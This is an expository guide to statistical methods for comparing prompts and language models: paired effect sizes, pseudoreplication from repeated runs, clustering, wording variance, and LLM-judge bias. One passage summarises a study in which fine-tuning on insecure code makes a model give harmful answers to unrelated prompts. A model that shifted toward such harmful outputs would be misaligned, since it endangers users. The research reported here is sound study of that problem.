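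The researcher then compares the whole confidence interval with this threshold. In the 200-question example, the gain was 5.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 10.4. This is evidence that B is better, but the interval includes gains below 2 points, so B may not be worth its cost. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions of fixes and breaks, the interval would run from about 4.0 to 7.0 points, and any gain in that range would justify B's cost.

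The threshold can also settle a comparison when the p-value is ambiguous. The two models on HellaSwag were 0.46 points apart, and two versions of the test gave p-values on either side of 0.05. The 95% interval for a gap like that runs from about 0 to 0.9 points, so if only gains of 2 points or more matter, the gap is too small whichever p-value is right.

Choosing a threshold is harder with rubric grades, because few people know how much a gain of 0.3 grades or a delta of 0.1 matters. It is often easier to start from the grade at which an answer becomes usable. A team that can use answers graded 4 or higher could require prompt B to raise the share of such answers by at least 5 percentage points. This turns the grades into right-or-wrong scores and discards the difference between a 1 and a 3, so it only makes sense if that difference doesn't matter to the team.

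Such a threshold is still a judgement, and a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any gain look important or trivial. Thresholds will also differ between users. Publishing the gain in the benchmark's own units, with its interval, lets each user apply their own.

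## Does Cliff's delta take account of the pairing?

The usual formula for Cliff's delta ignores the pairing. It compares every score under prompt B with every score under prompt A, regardless of which item each score came from. In the eight-item data, B scores higher than A on seven items, and the signed-rank test gives p = 0.016. But across all 64 comparisons between the two sets of scores, B scores higher in 35 and lower in 29. Delta is (35 − 29)/64 = 0.094, which is "negligible" by the usual cut-offs.

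### Reversing one column

Suppose B's scores had come in the opposite order, with 88 on item 1, 77 on item 2 and so on down to 9 on item 8. B would then score 78 points higher than A on item 1 and 71 points lower on item 8. It would score higher on four items and lower on the other four, with W+ = 20 and W− = 16, and the signed-rank p-value would rise to 216/256 = 0.84. Delta would still be 0.094, as it would for any other order of B's scores, because the two lists would contain the same scores as before.

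The mean gain also stays at 4.25 points, since the mean of the differences always equals the difference between the means. But its standard error rises from 1.0 to 18.3 points, so anyone who reports the mean with a paired interval will see the change.

Meissel and Yao also show, unintentionally, that Cliff's delta doesn't take account of the pairing. They present their small example as two dependent groups, the same people at Time 1 and Time 2, but there are six scores at Time 1 and five at Time 2. The formula accepts groups of different sizes, so it can't be using the pairs.

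Nadaf (2026) reports results much like the eight-item data in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf measured how strongly the first step of training on insecure code pushes a language model towards harmful answers to unrelated prompts, and compared this with training on the same code presented as teaching material. The push was stronger in the insecure-code condition than in the teaching condition for 69% of the 75 groups of prompts, and the p-value was about 0.0001, the smallest the test could give. Scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.99. Cliff's delta was only 0.075, and Nadaf calls the effect "consistent rather than large".

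According to Nadaf's appendix, paired designs use a paired form of delta. But if one condition is ahead in 69% of groups and there are no ties, the paired delta, which is the share of wins minus the share of losses, is about 0.38. The published 0.075 looks like the pooled delta, which mostly reflects how widely the prompts differ from each other.

### Cliff's three deltas

Norman Cliff knew that paired data needed different treatment and devoted a book chapter to correlated scores. The *orddom* documentation describes the three statistics he proposed for them.

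Within-pair delta (δ_w) is the share of items on which B beats A minus the share on which A beats B. Between-pair delta (δ_b) uses only comparisons across different items, such as B's score on item 3 against A's score on item 7. The third statistic is their sum, δ_w + δ_b, which Cliff intended for drawing a single conclusion about both kinds of change. The sum can reach 2, so it is hard to interpret as an effect size, and orddom converts only the other two statistics to Cohen's d.

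The usual pooled delta is a weighted average of the first two. With n items there are n² comparisons. The n comparisons on the same item add up to nδ_w, and the n(n − 1) comparisons across items add up to n(n − 1)δ_b. Dividing the total by n² gives

δ = δ_w/n + (1 − 1/n)δ_b

For the eight items, δ_w is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75 and δ_b is 0, so the pooled delta is δ = 0.75/8 = 0.094. B's consistent wins count only through δ_w, which has a weight of one eighth. With 1,000 items, δ_w could add at most 0.001 to δ, so δ would be practically the same as δ_b.

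Between-pair delta is zero here because A's scores are 10 points apart and no paired difference is larger than 8. B's answer to item 5 scores higher than A's answers to items 1 to 4 and lower than A's answers to items 6 to 8, just as A's answer to item 5 does. A gain affects the cross-item comparisons only when it is large enough to move B's score on one item past A's score on another.

| Scores under B | Within-pair | Between-pair | Pooled | Sum of within and between |
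|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the eight-item data | 0.75 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.75 |
| The same scores in reverse order | 0 | 0.107 | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| A's score plus 9 on every item | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| A's score plus 12 on every item | 1 | 0.25 | 0.344 | 1.25 |

The last two rows differ by 3 points per item, but pooled delta goes from "negligible" to "medium". Delta would change more gradually with real scores, which are less evenly spaced, but it would still depend on how far apart the items' scores are as well as on how much the prompt helps.

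With right-or-wrong scores, all three versions of delta are equal, so the choice between them matters only for grades and continuous scores. If B fixes 18 of 200 answers and breaks 7, within-pair delta is (18 − 7)/200 = 0.055. Pooled delta equals the gain in accuracy, which is also 0.055, so between-pair delta is 0.055 too, by the formula above.

### Intervals for paired scores

The choice of confidence interval matters for every kind of score. Cliff's standard interval assumes two independent groups, so it is too wide when the two prompts' scores rise and fall together.

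In the 200-question example, the formula for independent groups gives a standard error of 0.047 and an interval from −3.8 to 14.8 percentage points. The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.025 and an interval from 0.6 to 10.4 points. Only the paired interval excludes zero, although both are centred on the same gain of 5.5 points.

For within-pair delta, let d_i be +1 if B wins on item i, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The estimated variance is

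s_w² = Σ(d_i − δ_w)² / [n(n − 1)]

For the eight items this is 3.5/56 = 0.0625, so the standard error is 0.25. The formula printed in Cliff's book gives a standard error of 0.71, because it divides by n − 1 instead of n(n − 1). According to the orddom documentation, this is an error that gives the variance of a single item's result instead of that of the average across items.

Cliff's asymmetric interval for the within-pair delta of 0.75 runs from 0.01 to 0.96 with the normal critical value of 1.96, and from −0.14 to 0.97 with the t value for seven degrees of freedom. With so few items, whether the interval includes zero depends on which critical value is used. An exact binomial interval runs from −0.05 to 0.99. It includes zero, which is consistent with the sign test's p-value of 0.070.

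The variance of between-pair delta is more complicated. Let d_ij be the result of B's score on item i against A's score on item j. Let r_i be the average result of B's score on item i against A's scores on all the other items, and c_i the average result of B's other scores against A's score on item i. With all double sums over different items, orddom's formula simplifies to

s_b² = [(n − 1)² Σ(r_i + c_i − 2δ_b)² − ΣΣ(d_ij − δ_b)² − ΣΣ(d_ij − δ_b)(d_ji − δ_b)] / [n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)]

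The pairing affects the variance through the sum r_i + c_i. On a hard item, B's low score is below most of A's other scores, which makes r_i low. A's low score on the same item is below most of B's other scores, which makes c_i high. The two largely cancel, which reduces the variance. In the eight-item data they cancel exactly, so the estimated variance is zero, but eight items are too few to take that estimate literally.

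The variance of δ_w + δ_b is s_w² + s_b² plus twice their covariance, which orddom estimates as

[Σ d_i(r_i + c_i) − 2nδ_wδ_b] / [n(n − 2)]

The same three quantities give a paired standard error for pooled delta. For the eight items it is 0.03, whereas the formula for independent groups gives 0.30. The orddom documentation advises against asymmetric intervals for the sum of the two deltas, and warns that these intervals can reduce power for between-pair delta in small samples.

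Common software makes it easy to use the wrong interval. Meissel and Yao's web app accepts data from two time points but computes delta with the effsize package, whose interval is for independent groups. The package that contains *rank_biserial* has a separate function for Cliff's delta, with no paired option.

### Should pairing make an effect look larger?

Meissel and Yao explain within-pair delta in a footnote, but they recommend the pooled version for most paired studies. They follow a 1996 paper by Dunlap and colleagues on combining results from paired experiments. In their view, matching makes an estimate more reliable but generally gives no reason to change the size of the effect. They allow exceptions where the research question calls for them, such as in special education studies with few pupils.

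Their argument is easiest to see with Cohen's d. Dividing the eight-item gain of 4.25 by the spread of the original scores, about 26 points, gives 0.16. Dividing it by the spread of the paired differences, 2.9 points, gives 1.46. The same gain is therefore below Cohen's threshold for "small" in the first version and far above "large" in the second. *PsyAgent* (2026), a paper on human-like AI agents, reports the second version, called d_z, alongside signed-rank p-values and bootstrap intervals for the mean difference. For paired data, orddom keeps the original standard deviations to avoid overstating the effect.

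Within-pair delta has a similar problem. For normal scores with equal spread, the earlier conversion from Cohen's d gives a pooled delta of 2Φ(d/√2) − 1, whatever the correlation r between the two prompts' scores. The paired differences have a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)), in units of the original spread, so

δ_w = 2Φ(d/√(2(1 − r))) − 1

For a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives:

| Correlation between the prompts' scores | Pooled delta | Within-pair delta |
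|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The average gain is the same in every row. Two studies of the same prompt could therefore report very different within-pair deltas just because one benchmark had a wider range of difficulty.

This is a serious problem for anyone who combines studies. In the supplement to *Recommendations for Analysing and Meta-Analysing Small Sample Size Software Engineering Experiments*, Kitchenham and Madeyski distinguish effect sizes for personal improvement from effect sizes for the difference between treatments. They expect the first kind to be larger when repeated measurements are positively correlated, and warn against averaging the two kinds together. They also found that many software-engineering studies used non-parametric tests on repeated measurements without discussing what the design implied.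 A review of prompting studies could wrongly average a delta of 0.094 from one paper with a delta of 0.75 from another, when both numbers could describe the same eight items.

The argument for within-pair measures is that a paired test and its effect size should describe the same quantity. In a report of "p = 0.016, δ = 0.094", the p-value comes from the differences on each item, while delta comes mostly from comparisons between answers to different items. Reading the two together can therefore mislead readers into concluding that B's advantage is real but negligible. For the signed-rank test, Fiel Peres accordingly lists only effect sizes that use the pairs.

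Dunlap's rule also works better for means than for delta. The mean gain is the same whether or not the pairs are used, so the argument about Cohen's d is only about what to divide that gain by. Ignoring the pairs changes which comparisons delta counts, and can even reverse its sign. Suppose a benchmark has three kinds of item in equal numbers, on which A scores 10, 20 and 30 while B scores 11, 21 and 0. B scores higher on two thirds of the items, so within-pair delta is +0.33. When each of B's three scores is compared with each of A's, B wins three comparisons and loses six, so pooled delta is −0.33.

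Someone choosing between prompts A and B wants to know how often B would give the better answer to the same question. Within-pair delta measures this. Pooled delta instead compares B's answer to one random question with A's answer to a different random question. *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), a blog post, makes a related point about medical trials. It accepts that the all-pairs statistic gives the chance that a random treated patient does better than a random untreated one, but adds that "this may tell us precious little".

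Pooled delta is still useful for comparing a result with studies that ran each prompt on separate items, since those studies have no pairs. It also shows whether the gain is large relative to the differences between items. Within-pair delta is better for choosing between two prompts tested on the same items, provided the report also gives the size of the gains in points.

### An effect size made from the signed ranks

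The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation uses the same rank sums as the signed-rank test:

r = (W+ − W−)/(W+ + W−)

For the eight items, the correlation is (35 − 1)/36 = 0.94. It is higher than the within-pair delta of 0.75 because B's only loss has the lowest rank. Since W+ counts the positive Walsh averages, the correlation is also the share of Walsh averages that favour B minus the share that favour A when no average is exactly zero, here 35/36 minus 1/36.

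Even specialists sometimes confuse within-pair delta with the matched-pairs correlation. *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) describes the correlation as the proportion of pairs that differ in one direction minus the proportion that differ in the other, which is within-pair delta. Its example has two pairs in one direction and one in the other, which gives 1/3 under this definition, but the paper reports 2/3. The rank sums would give 2/3 if the single pair in the other direction had the smallest difference, since (5 − 1)/6 = 2/3. Fiel Peres distinguishes the two statistics in an example about glucose. Of ten people, six had lower readings afterwards and four had higher ones, so within-pair delta is 0.20 in favour of a decrease, while the rank sums of 34 and 21 give a correlation of 0.24.

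No single effect size fully describes a set of paired differences. The table compares four effect sizes on the eight-item data, the reversed scores, a case where B gains 34 points on one of eight items and ties on the rest, and the earlier 20 items with 18 one-point gains and two 20-point losses.

| Effect size | Eight items | Reversed scores | One gain of 34 | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-pair delta | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
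| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.94 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Hodges-Lehmann estimate | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean gain | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.1 |

The mean gain is the same in the first three cases, although B wins on seven items in the first, four in the second and one in the third. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is also the same for the original data and the reversed scores, and it does not reflect the single large gain at all. Within-pair delta does not depend on the size of the wins and losses, so it is highest for the 20 items, even though B has the lower average there.

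The rank-biserial correlation does not measure how many points B gains. It is 1 whether B scores 0.01 or 50 points higher on every item. It also leaves out ties when the signed-rank test drops zeros, so one gain and seven ties give the maximum value. With 18 fixes and 7 breaks, it is 11/25 = 0.44, whether the benchmark has 200 questions or 2,000. That is "large" by the cut-offs Fiel Peres suggests, even though accuracy on 2,000 questions rises by only 0.55 percentage points.

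Software settings can change the correlation too. The R Project's *Matched-pairs rank biserial correlation coefficient* describes a function that can drop zero differences either before ranking or, as Pratt proposed, after it. In the earlier example of 60 graded answers, with 14 gains of one grade, four losses of two grades and 42 ties, dropping the zeros before ranking gives 39/171 = 0.23. Under Pratt's rule, the formula above gives 459/927 = 0.50.

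Within-pair delta avoids this problem because it counts ties as part of the total. For these answers it is (14 − 4)/60 = 0.17 under either rule. It also doesn't require ranking the differences between grades. In the earlier rubric example with six gains and three losses, renumbering the top grade changes the rank-biserial correlation from −0.07 to 0.73, while within-pair delta stays at 0.33. The documentation of *pairedSampleDominance*, the R function that computes within-pair delta, recommends it for truly ordinal data.

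## What counts as one observation?

The signed-rank test and the intervals for Cliff's delta both depend on n, the number of observations. In the eight-item data, n was clearly 8, but it is less obvious when a researcher runs 200 questions in three languages on four models, with five random seeds each. (A seed is the number that starts a model's random choices, so a new seed usually gives a somewhat different answer.) This experiment produces 12,000 paired differences, but a test with n = 12,000 would probably give a p-value that is far too small.

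The signed-rank test assumes that, if the prompts are equally good, the sign of each difference is an independent coin toss. Repeated runs of one question break this assumption. If prompt B suits a question and wins with the first seed, it will probably win with the second seed too.

The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| One observation is | The test can support the claim that |
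|---|---|
| an item | B is better on new questions of this kind |
| a data set | B is better on new benchmarks |
| a model | B is better with other models |
| a language | B is better in other languages |
| a random seed | B would score higher again on the same questions |
| a wording of the prompt | the method behind B is better, however people phrase it |

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave psychological questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English, five times each. That makes 90 runs, but the repeated runs agreed closely, so for a claim about language models in general the sample size is nine. It may be effectively smaller, because two of the Claude models gave nearly the same answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists about the same problem. Treating repeated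 answers from one model as if they came from different people makes confidence intervals too narrow.

### Ten questions entered as a hundred pairs

Counting related measurements as if they were independent observations is called pseudoreplication. The term comes from ecology. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) found the error in 48% of the field experiments he reviewed that used statistical tests. One of his examples compares how fast maple leaves rot at two depths in a lake. An ecologist puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and finds a significant difference. This is evidence that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

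In prompt comparisons, the most common temptation is to count repeated runs as extra pairs. Suppose prompt B scores higher than prompt A on seven of ten questions and lower on three. No two differences are the same size, and the three losses have ranks 2, 5 and 8, so W− is 15 and W+ is 40. The exact p-value is 0.23, which is weak evidence that the prompts differ.

Now suppose the researcher runs each question with ten seeds and enters 100 pairs. To make the problem clear, assume the model gives the same answers with every seed. The table shows the p-values from the normal approximation, corrected for ties.

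| Runs per question | Pairs entered | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00007 |

The extra runs add no information, yet three runs per question are enough to make the result "significant". With ten identical runs per question, the test would give a significant result for two equally good prompts more than half of the time. Repeating every score ten times does not change Cliff's delta, but it shrinks the standard error, so the confidence interval is too narrow.

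The remedy is to average the differences within each question, then run the test on the ten averages. Here that gives p = 0.23 again, whatever the number of runs. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) links the error to Hurlbert's work and quotes Miller's advice to compute standard errors from the average score on each question.

If a researcher averages right-or-wrong scores across runs, a question that the model gets right in seven runs out of ten has a score of 0.7. McNemar's test requires binary scores, so it no longer applies. The researcher has to use a test for continuous scores, and the signed-rank test's symmetry assumption matters again.

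Real runs are rarely identical. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that a model's answers can depend on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing, even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove random choices. Repeated runs therefore carry some information, and averaging them is a proper way to use it.

### Data noise and prediction noise

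How much do repeated runs help? Wang splits the variance of a paired difference into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

B's true advantage on a question is the average difference over infinitely many runs. Data variance measures how much this advantage varies from question to question, and prediction variance measures how much the difference on a single question varies from run to run. Wang calls the resulting uncertainties data noise and prediction noise.

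With N questions and K runs of each prompt on every question, the standard error of the average gain is

√[(data variance + prediction variance/K)/N]

More runs reduce only the prediction part. More questions reduce both parts.

Wang measured the two kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

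If the prediction variance is four times the data variance, averaging four runs per question instead of one reduces the total standard error by 37%, and averaging 16 halves it. No number of runs can reduce it by more than 55%, because the data noise remains. Using four times as many questions with one run each would also halve it, with a quarter as many runs in total as 16 per question. Adding questions is therefore better when new ones are available, and averaging over runs is most useful when the benchmark is fixed.

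On HumanEval, Wang estimates that averaging repeated answers to each question reduces the gap needed for p < 0.05 from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The gain can be larger when the two systems are very similar. In one comparison of two training runs started from the same model, the data standard error was about a sixth of the prediction standard error, so averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer. Averaging should help at least as much with two similar prompts, but less with a prompt that changes how the model works through a problem, because its effect may differ a lot from question to question.

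Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for averaging. On the programming benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. At a lower temperature, a model answers more consistently, but it also consistently fails some questions that it would otherwise get right some of the time.

Averaging can also change the effect size. Suppose prompt A has a 60% chance of getting each question right and prompt B a 65% chance. With one run per question, within-pair delta is 0.05 on average. It rises to about 0.18 when each score is the average of ten runs and about 0.53 with 100 runs, because B scores higher on more of the questions. Delta approaches 1 as the number of runs grows, although the mean gain stays at 5 percentage points. A paper that reports a within-pair delta should therefore state how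 many runs went into each score. The single-run value is the relevant one for users who will see only one answer.

Some researchers make the opposite mistake and use the runs as the observations. They run the whole benchmark with ten seeds, calculate each prompt's average score for every seed, and test the ten pairs of averages. If B is ahead every time, the signed-rank p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. But every run used the same questions, so the test does not account for data noise. In NIST's terms, the result supports a claim about benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. The pairing is also arbitrary, since A's third run usually has no more in common with B's third run than with B's seventh.

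Published leaderboards have the same problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 computer tasks and bases its intervals on reruns of those tasks. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16. The wider intervals account for both the sampling of tasks and the choice of harness, the software through which a model carries out the tasks, so task sampling explains only part of the change.

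### Benchmarks as the unit

A prompt that works on new mathematics questions may fail on legal ones. To claim that a method works across tasks, researchers need to test it on several data sets and treat each as one observation. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argued for this design and recommended the signed-rank test for it. Demšar was comparing classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort examples into categories, but the argument also applies to prompts.

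Demšar argues that results from separate data sets are independent, while repeated results from one data set usually are not. Repeated runs within a data set should therefore be used only to make its score more reliable. He also doubts that score differences on unrelated tasks are comparable enough to average. A gain of 2 points may be trivial on one benchmark and impressive on another. He prefers the signed-rank test to the t-test because it uses only the order of the differences.

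He also argues against counting only the data sets on which the difference is significant. If one method beat another on all of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly, luck would be an implausible explanation. Counting only significant differences would ignore the evidence from that consistency.

The price is a very small sample. Five benchmarks with 10,000 questions each give n = 5, one short of the six pairs that the exact signed-rank test needs to reach p < 0.05. Demšar says that n is usually well below 30. His own example, a comparison of two versions of a decision-tree program, has 14 data sets. With ten benchmarks, the sign test needs at least nine wins, so a prompt that truly wins on 80% of all benchmarks would reach significance only 38% of the time. (Demšar's table for the sign test is too lenient in places. It accepts five wins out of five at the two-sided 5% level, although the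 exact p-value is 0.0625.)

Benchmarks may not be independent of each other either. MMLU-Pro, for instance, reuses many questions from the older MMLU, so winning on both is weaker evidence than winning on two unrelated benchmarks. Researchers also choose benchmarks because they are popular or convenient, so it is unclear which new benchmarks a result would generalize to. Still, a result across ten data sets is better evidence that a prompting method works broadly than a tiny p-value from one data set.

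### Questions that come in groups

Questions within one benchmark can be related too. Several may refer to the same passage, follow the same template or come from the same subject. If prompt B helps with one question about a passage, it may well help with the others. Statisticians call such groups clusters and measure their influence with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of items per cluster. The ICC, or intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the paired differences within a cluster are. It is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are no more alike than differences from separate clusters. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. For ten identical runs of each question, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 1 = 10, so the 100 pairs are as informative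 as 10 independent pairs.

Kotawala applied this formula to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. By the 80% standard that Kotawala also used for the 40 leaderboard comparisons, the benchmark was too small to resolve four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking, even if all questions were independent. With subjects as clusters, the number rose to six.

The fourth and fifth models are an example of this. They were 6.6 percentage points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. The ICC was only 0.036, but each subject has about 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5 and the required number rose to 13,621. The gap came mainly from particular subjects. Clustering mattered much less for the typical pair of models, with a median design effect of 1.88.

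Fourteen clusters is well below the common minimum of about 50 that Didenko and colleagues cite for the usual cluster corrections, which tend to underestimate the variance when there are fewer. Kotawala therefore checked the result in several ways. Leaving out each subject in turn always gave five or six unresolved pairs. Assigning questions to 14 random groups brought the count back to four, as expected. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping questions by difficulty gave nine. The last figure deserves less weight because Kotawala measured difficulty by the same models' scores.

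Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on the claim. If the claim is about exactly these 14 subjects, in these proportions, the differences between subjects are part of the result and not a source of chance. Didenko and colleagues cite a supporting argument by Abadie and others that the need for a correction depends on how the researcher drew the sample, and that correlation within groups is not enough to require one. The rise from four to six therefore matters for a claim about knowledge in general, for which the 14 subjects are only examples. Several questions about one passage are a clearer case for clustering, since hardly anyone cares about that particular passage.

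The signed-rank test has no built-in correction for clusters. The simplest solution is again to average the differences within each cluster and test the averages, although this gives small and large clusters equal weight. Alternatively, a permutation test can flip the signs of all the differences in a cluster together, or a bootstrap can resample whole clusters. Kaplan (2026) uses a bootstrap of this kind in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. To measure changes in a model's behaviour, he wrote 30 basic questions for each of two traits and worded each question six ways. He treats the sample size for a trait as 30, not 180, and resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

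### One wording per method

Many papers compare prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning and asking for the answer alone, but test only one wording of each. Each question is then another measurement of the same two wordings, so the study has only one observation of each method. A thousand questions can show that one wording works better than the other, but they can't show whether the difference comes from the method or from how it was worded.

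Suppose the accuracy of a method varies across wordings of its prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If two methods are equally good on average and each is tested with one randomly chosen wording, the difference between their accuracies has a standard deviation of about √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points. Now suppose one method leads by 2 points on a large benchmark, and the standard error from the questions is 0.5. Then z is 4 and the p-value is tiny. Including the variation between wordings raises the standard error to √(0.5² + 2.1²) = 2.2 and lowers z to 0.9. Adding more questions would reduce only the 0.5.

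Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Three language models judged the same matches, using five wordings of the instructions. Messing treated the average over all judges and wordings as the true value, and computed ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. With 100 matches the intervals had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of one particular setup.

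In Messing's studies of safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of wording, judge and other factors, so the correct intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide. (Kaplan cites 40 to 60%, the figure from an earlier version of the paper.) These tasks leave a lot of room for judgement, and Messing expects the problem to be worse for more subjective and complex tasks.

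In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the text of benchmark questions without changing their meaning. They tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy that each type of change caused.

| Model | Paraphrases | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Typos and spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.5% |
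| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9% | 1.9% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 14.8% | 9.4% |

Paraphrases lowered most models' accuracy only slightly, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by more than many published gains from prompting. Accuracy can also vary between paraphrases even when the drop is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best and worst paraphrases were 3.2% apart, because some of them raised its accuracy. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them unusually easy for other models to process.

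Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's right-or-wrong scores to such changes. This is an upper limit, because they ran each version once and so could not separate the effect of wording from prediction noise. They also reworded the questions, not the instructions of a prompting method, so their results are only a rough guide to how much two wordings of one method would differ. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* comes closer to measuring that difference. In its tests, prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, raising it on some types of task and lowering it on others.

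Comparisons between models may be more stable than their scores, but that is no reason to expect the same of prompting methods. Didenko and colleagues found that models kept much the same order when the role, topic or language changed, even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. They also describe PromptEval, in which 100 prompt templates produced a spread of about 10% within MMLU subjects while the overall ranking of models hardly changed. Romanou and colleagues, however, found that a single change to the text altered the ranking in 63% of cases. All three studies compare models that receive the same wording, so the effect of a wording that is bad for every model cancels out. It does not cancel when two prompting methods are compared, because their wordings necessarily differ.

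A single wording is enough when the claim is about that exact prompt, such as one a company is about to deploy. To make a claim about a method, the researcher needs several wordings of each method, ideally written by people who don't know the results. Averaging each question's scores over the wordings and then testing across questions makes the comparison fairer, but the conclusion still applies only to those wordings.

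To generalize to new wordings, the researcher has to count each wording as one observation. If the two methods use separate wordings, the scores have no natural pairs, so the Mann-Whitney test applies to each wording's average score. The lowest two-sided p-value it can reach is 0.029 with four wordings per method and 0.1 with three. The researcher can create pairs by writing several basic prompts and adding the method's instruction to each. The signed-rank test again needs at least six pairs.

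## Can the test be trusted when a language model gives the scores?

A significance test does not correct errors in the scores. When an LLM judge grades the answers, each paired difference is the true difference in quality plus the difference between the judge's two errors. Equal leniency towards both prompts cancels out. But if the judge favours longer answers and prompt B makes answers longer, B gains points for length rather than quality.

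More items make this false gain look more certain. Suppose prompts A and B are equally good, but the judge scores B's answers 0.1 grades too high on average, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 100 items, the typical z is 1.25 (p = 0.21). With 400 items it is 2.5 (p = 0.012), and with 1,600 it is 5 (p < 0.000001). With enough items, the test correctly detects a difference in the judge's scores, but that difference comes from the judge's bias rather than from better answers.

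The direction of length bias depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured five judges' preference for padded answers, where zero means no preference. Llama and two Gemini models preferred them (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). Formatting had a larger effect, with a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown over plain prose. A prompt that asks for headings and bullet points could therefore get higher scores from layout alone. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on the benchmark MT-Bench, but warns against generalizing from one rubric and one way of measuring length.

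### Why high agreement is no protection

Researchers often justify using a judge's scores by showing that the judge agrees with human raters on a small sample. Arawjo tested this justification with simulations. He generated human scores with no true difference between the groups, so every significant result was a false positive. He then turned the human scores into judge scores by adding random error and, in some scenarios, a bias of 0.07 or 0.30 standard deviations towards one group. The random error ranged from almost none to enough to hide any difference in quality.

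On grades from 1 to 5, the false positive rate peaked when agreement between the judge and humans was about 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". It returned to 5% only above 0.99. Arawjo used several measures of agreement, and this pattern held for both the intraclass correlation and quadratic-weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements most. On continuous scores, the false positive rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and humans. On right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement reduced the rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

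In scenarios without bias, the false positive rate stayed near 5% at every level of agreement between the judge and humans, so high agreement does not itself cause false positives. But when a judge has little random error, it agrees closely with humans and the test can more easily detect a small bias in its scores.

Rounding explains why the risk falls again near perfect agreement. Suppose the judge adds 0.34 grades to every answer from prompt B, which is 0.30 standard deviations in Arawjo's simulated grades, and then rounds to a whole grade. If its random error is tiny, a true grade of 3 becomes about 3.34 and rounds back to 3, so the bias disappears. With more random error, some answers cross the halfway point to the next grade, and the bias remains after rounding. The table shows this effect for 100 items whose true paired differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The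 calculation ignores the ends of the scale.

| Standard deviation of the judge's random error | Weighted kappa | Average bias after rounding | Typical z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 grade | 0.70 | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 grades | 0.87 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 grades | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

Arawjo's results on a 7-point scale fit this explanation. The risk on that scale peaked at an agreement of 0.92 to 0.95, which he attributes to half a point being a smaller fraction of the spread of scores. Continuous scores are not rounded, so their risk keeps rising as agreement increases. The exact rates depend on the biases he chose to simulate, and they do not measure the share of published findings that are false.

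### A false finding, and a hidden gain

Arawjo also shows the problem using real essays and judge scores, with an invented researcher who wants to know whether students write better on some topics than others. US students learning English wrote the 860 essays, which cover four topics. Six language models from six providers grade each essay, and the researcher averages their grades. Two human raters also grade 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing the topic condition. Their weighted kappa with the judges is 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement".

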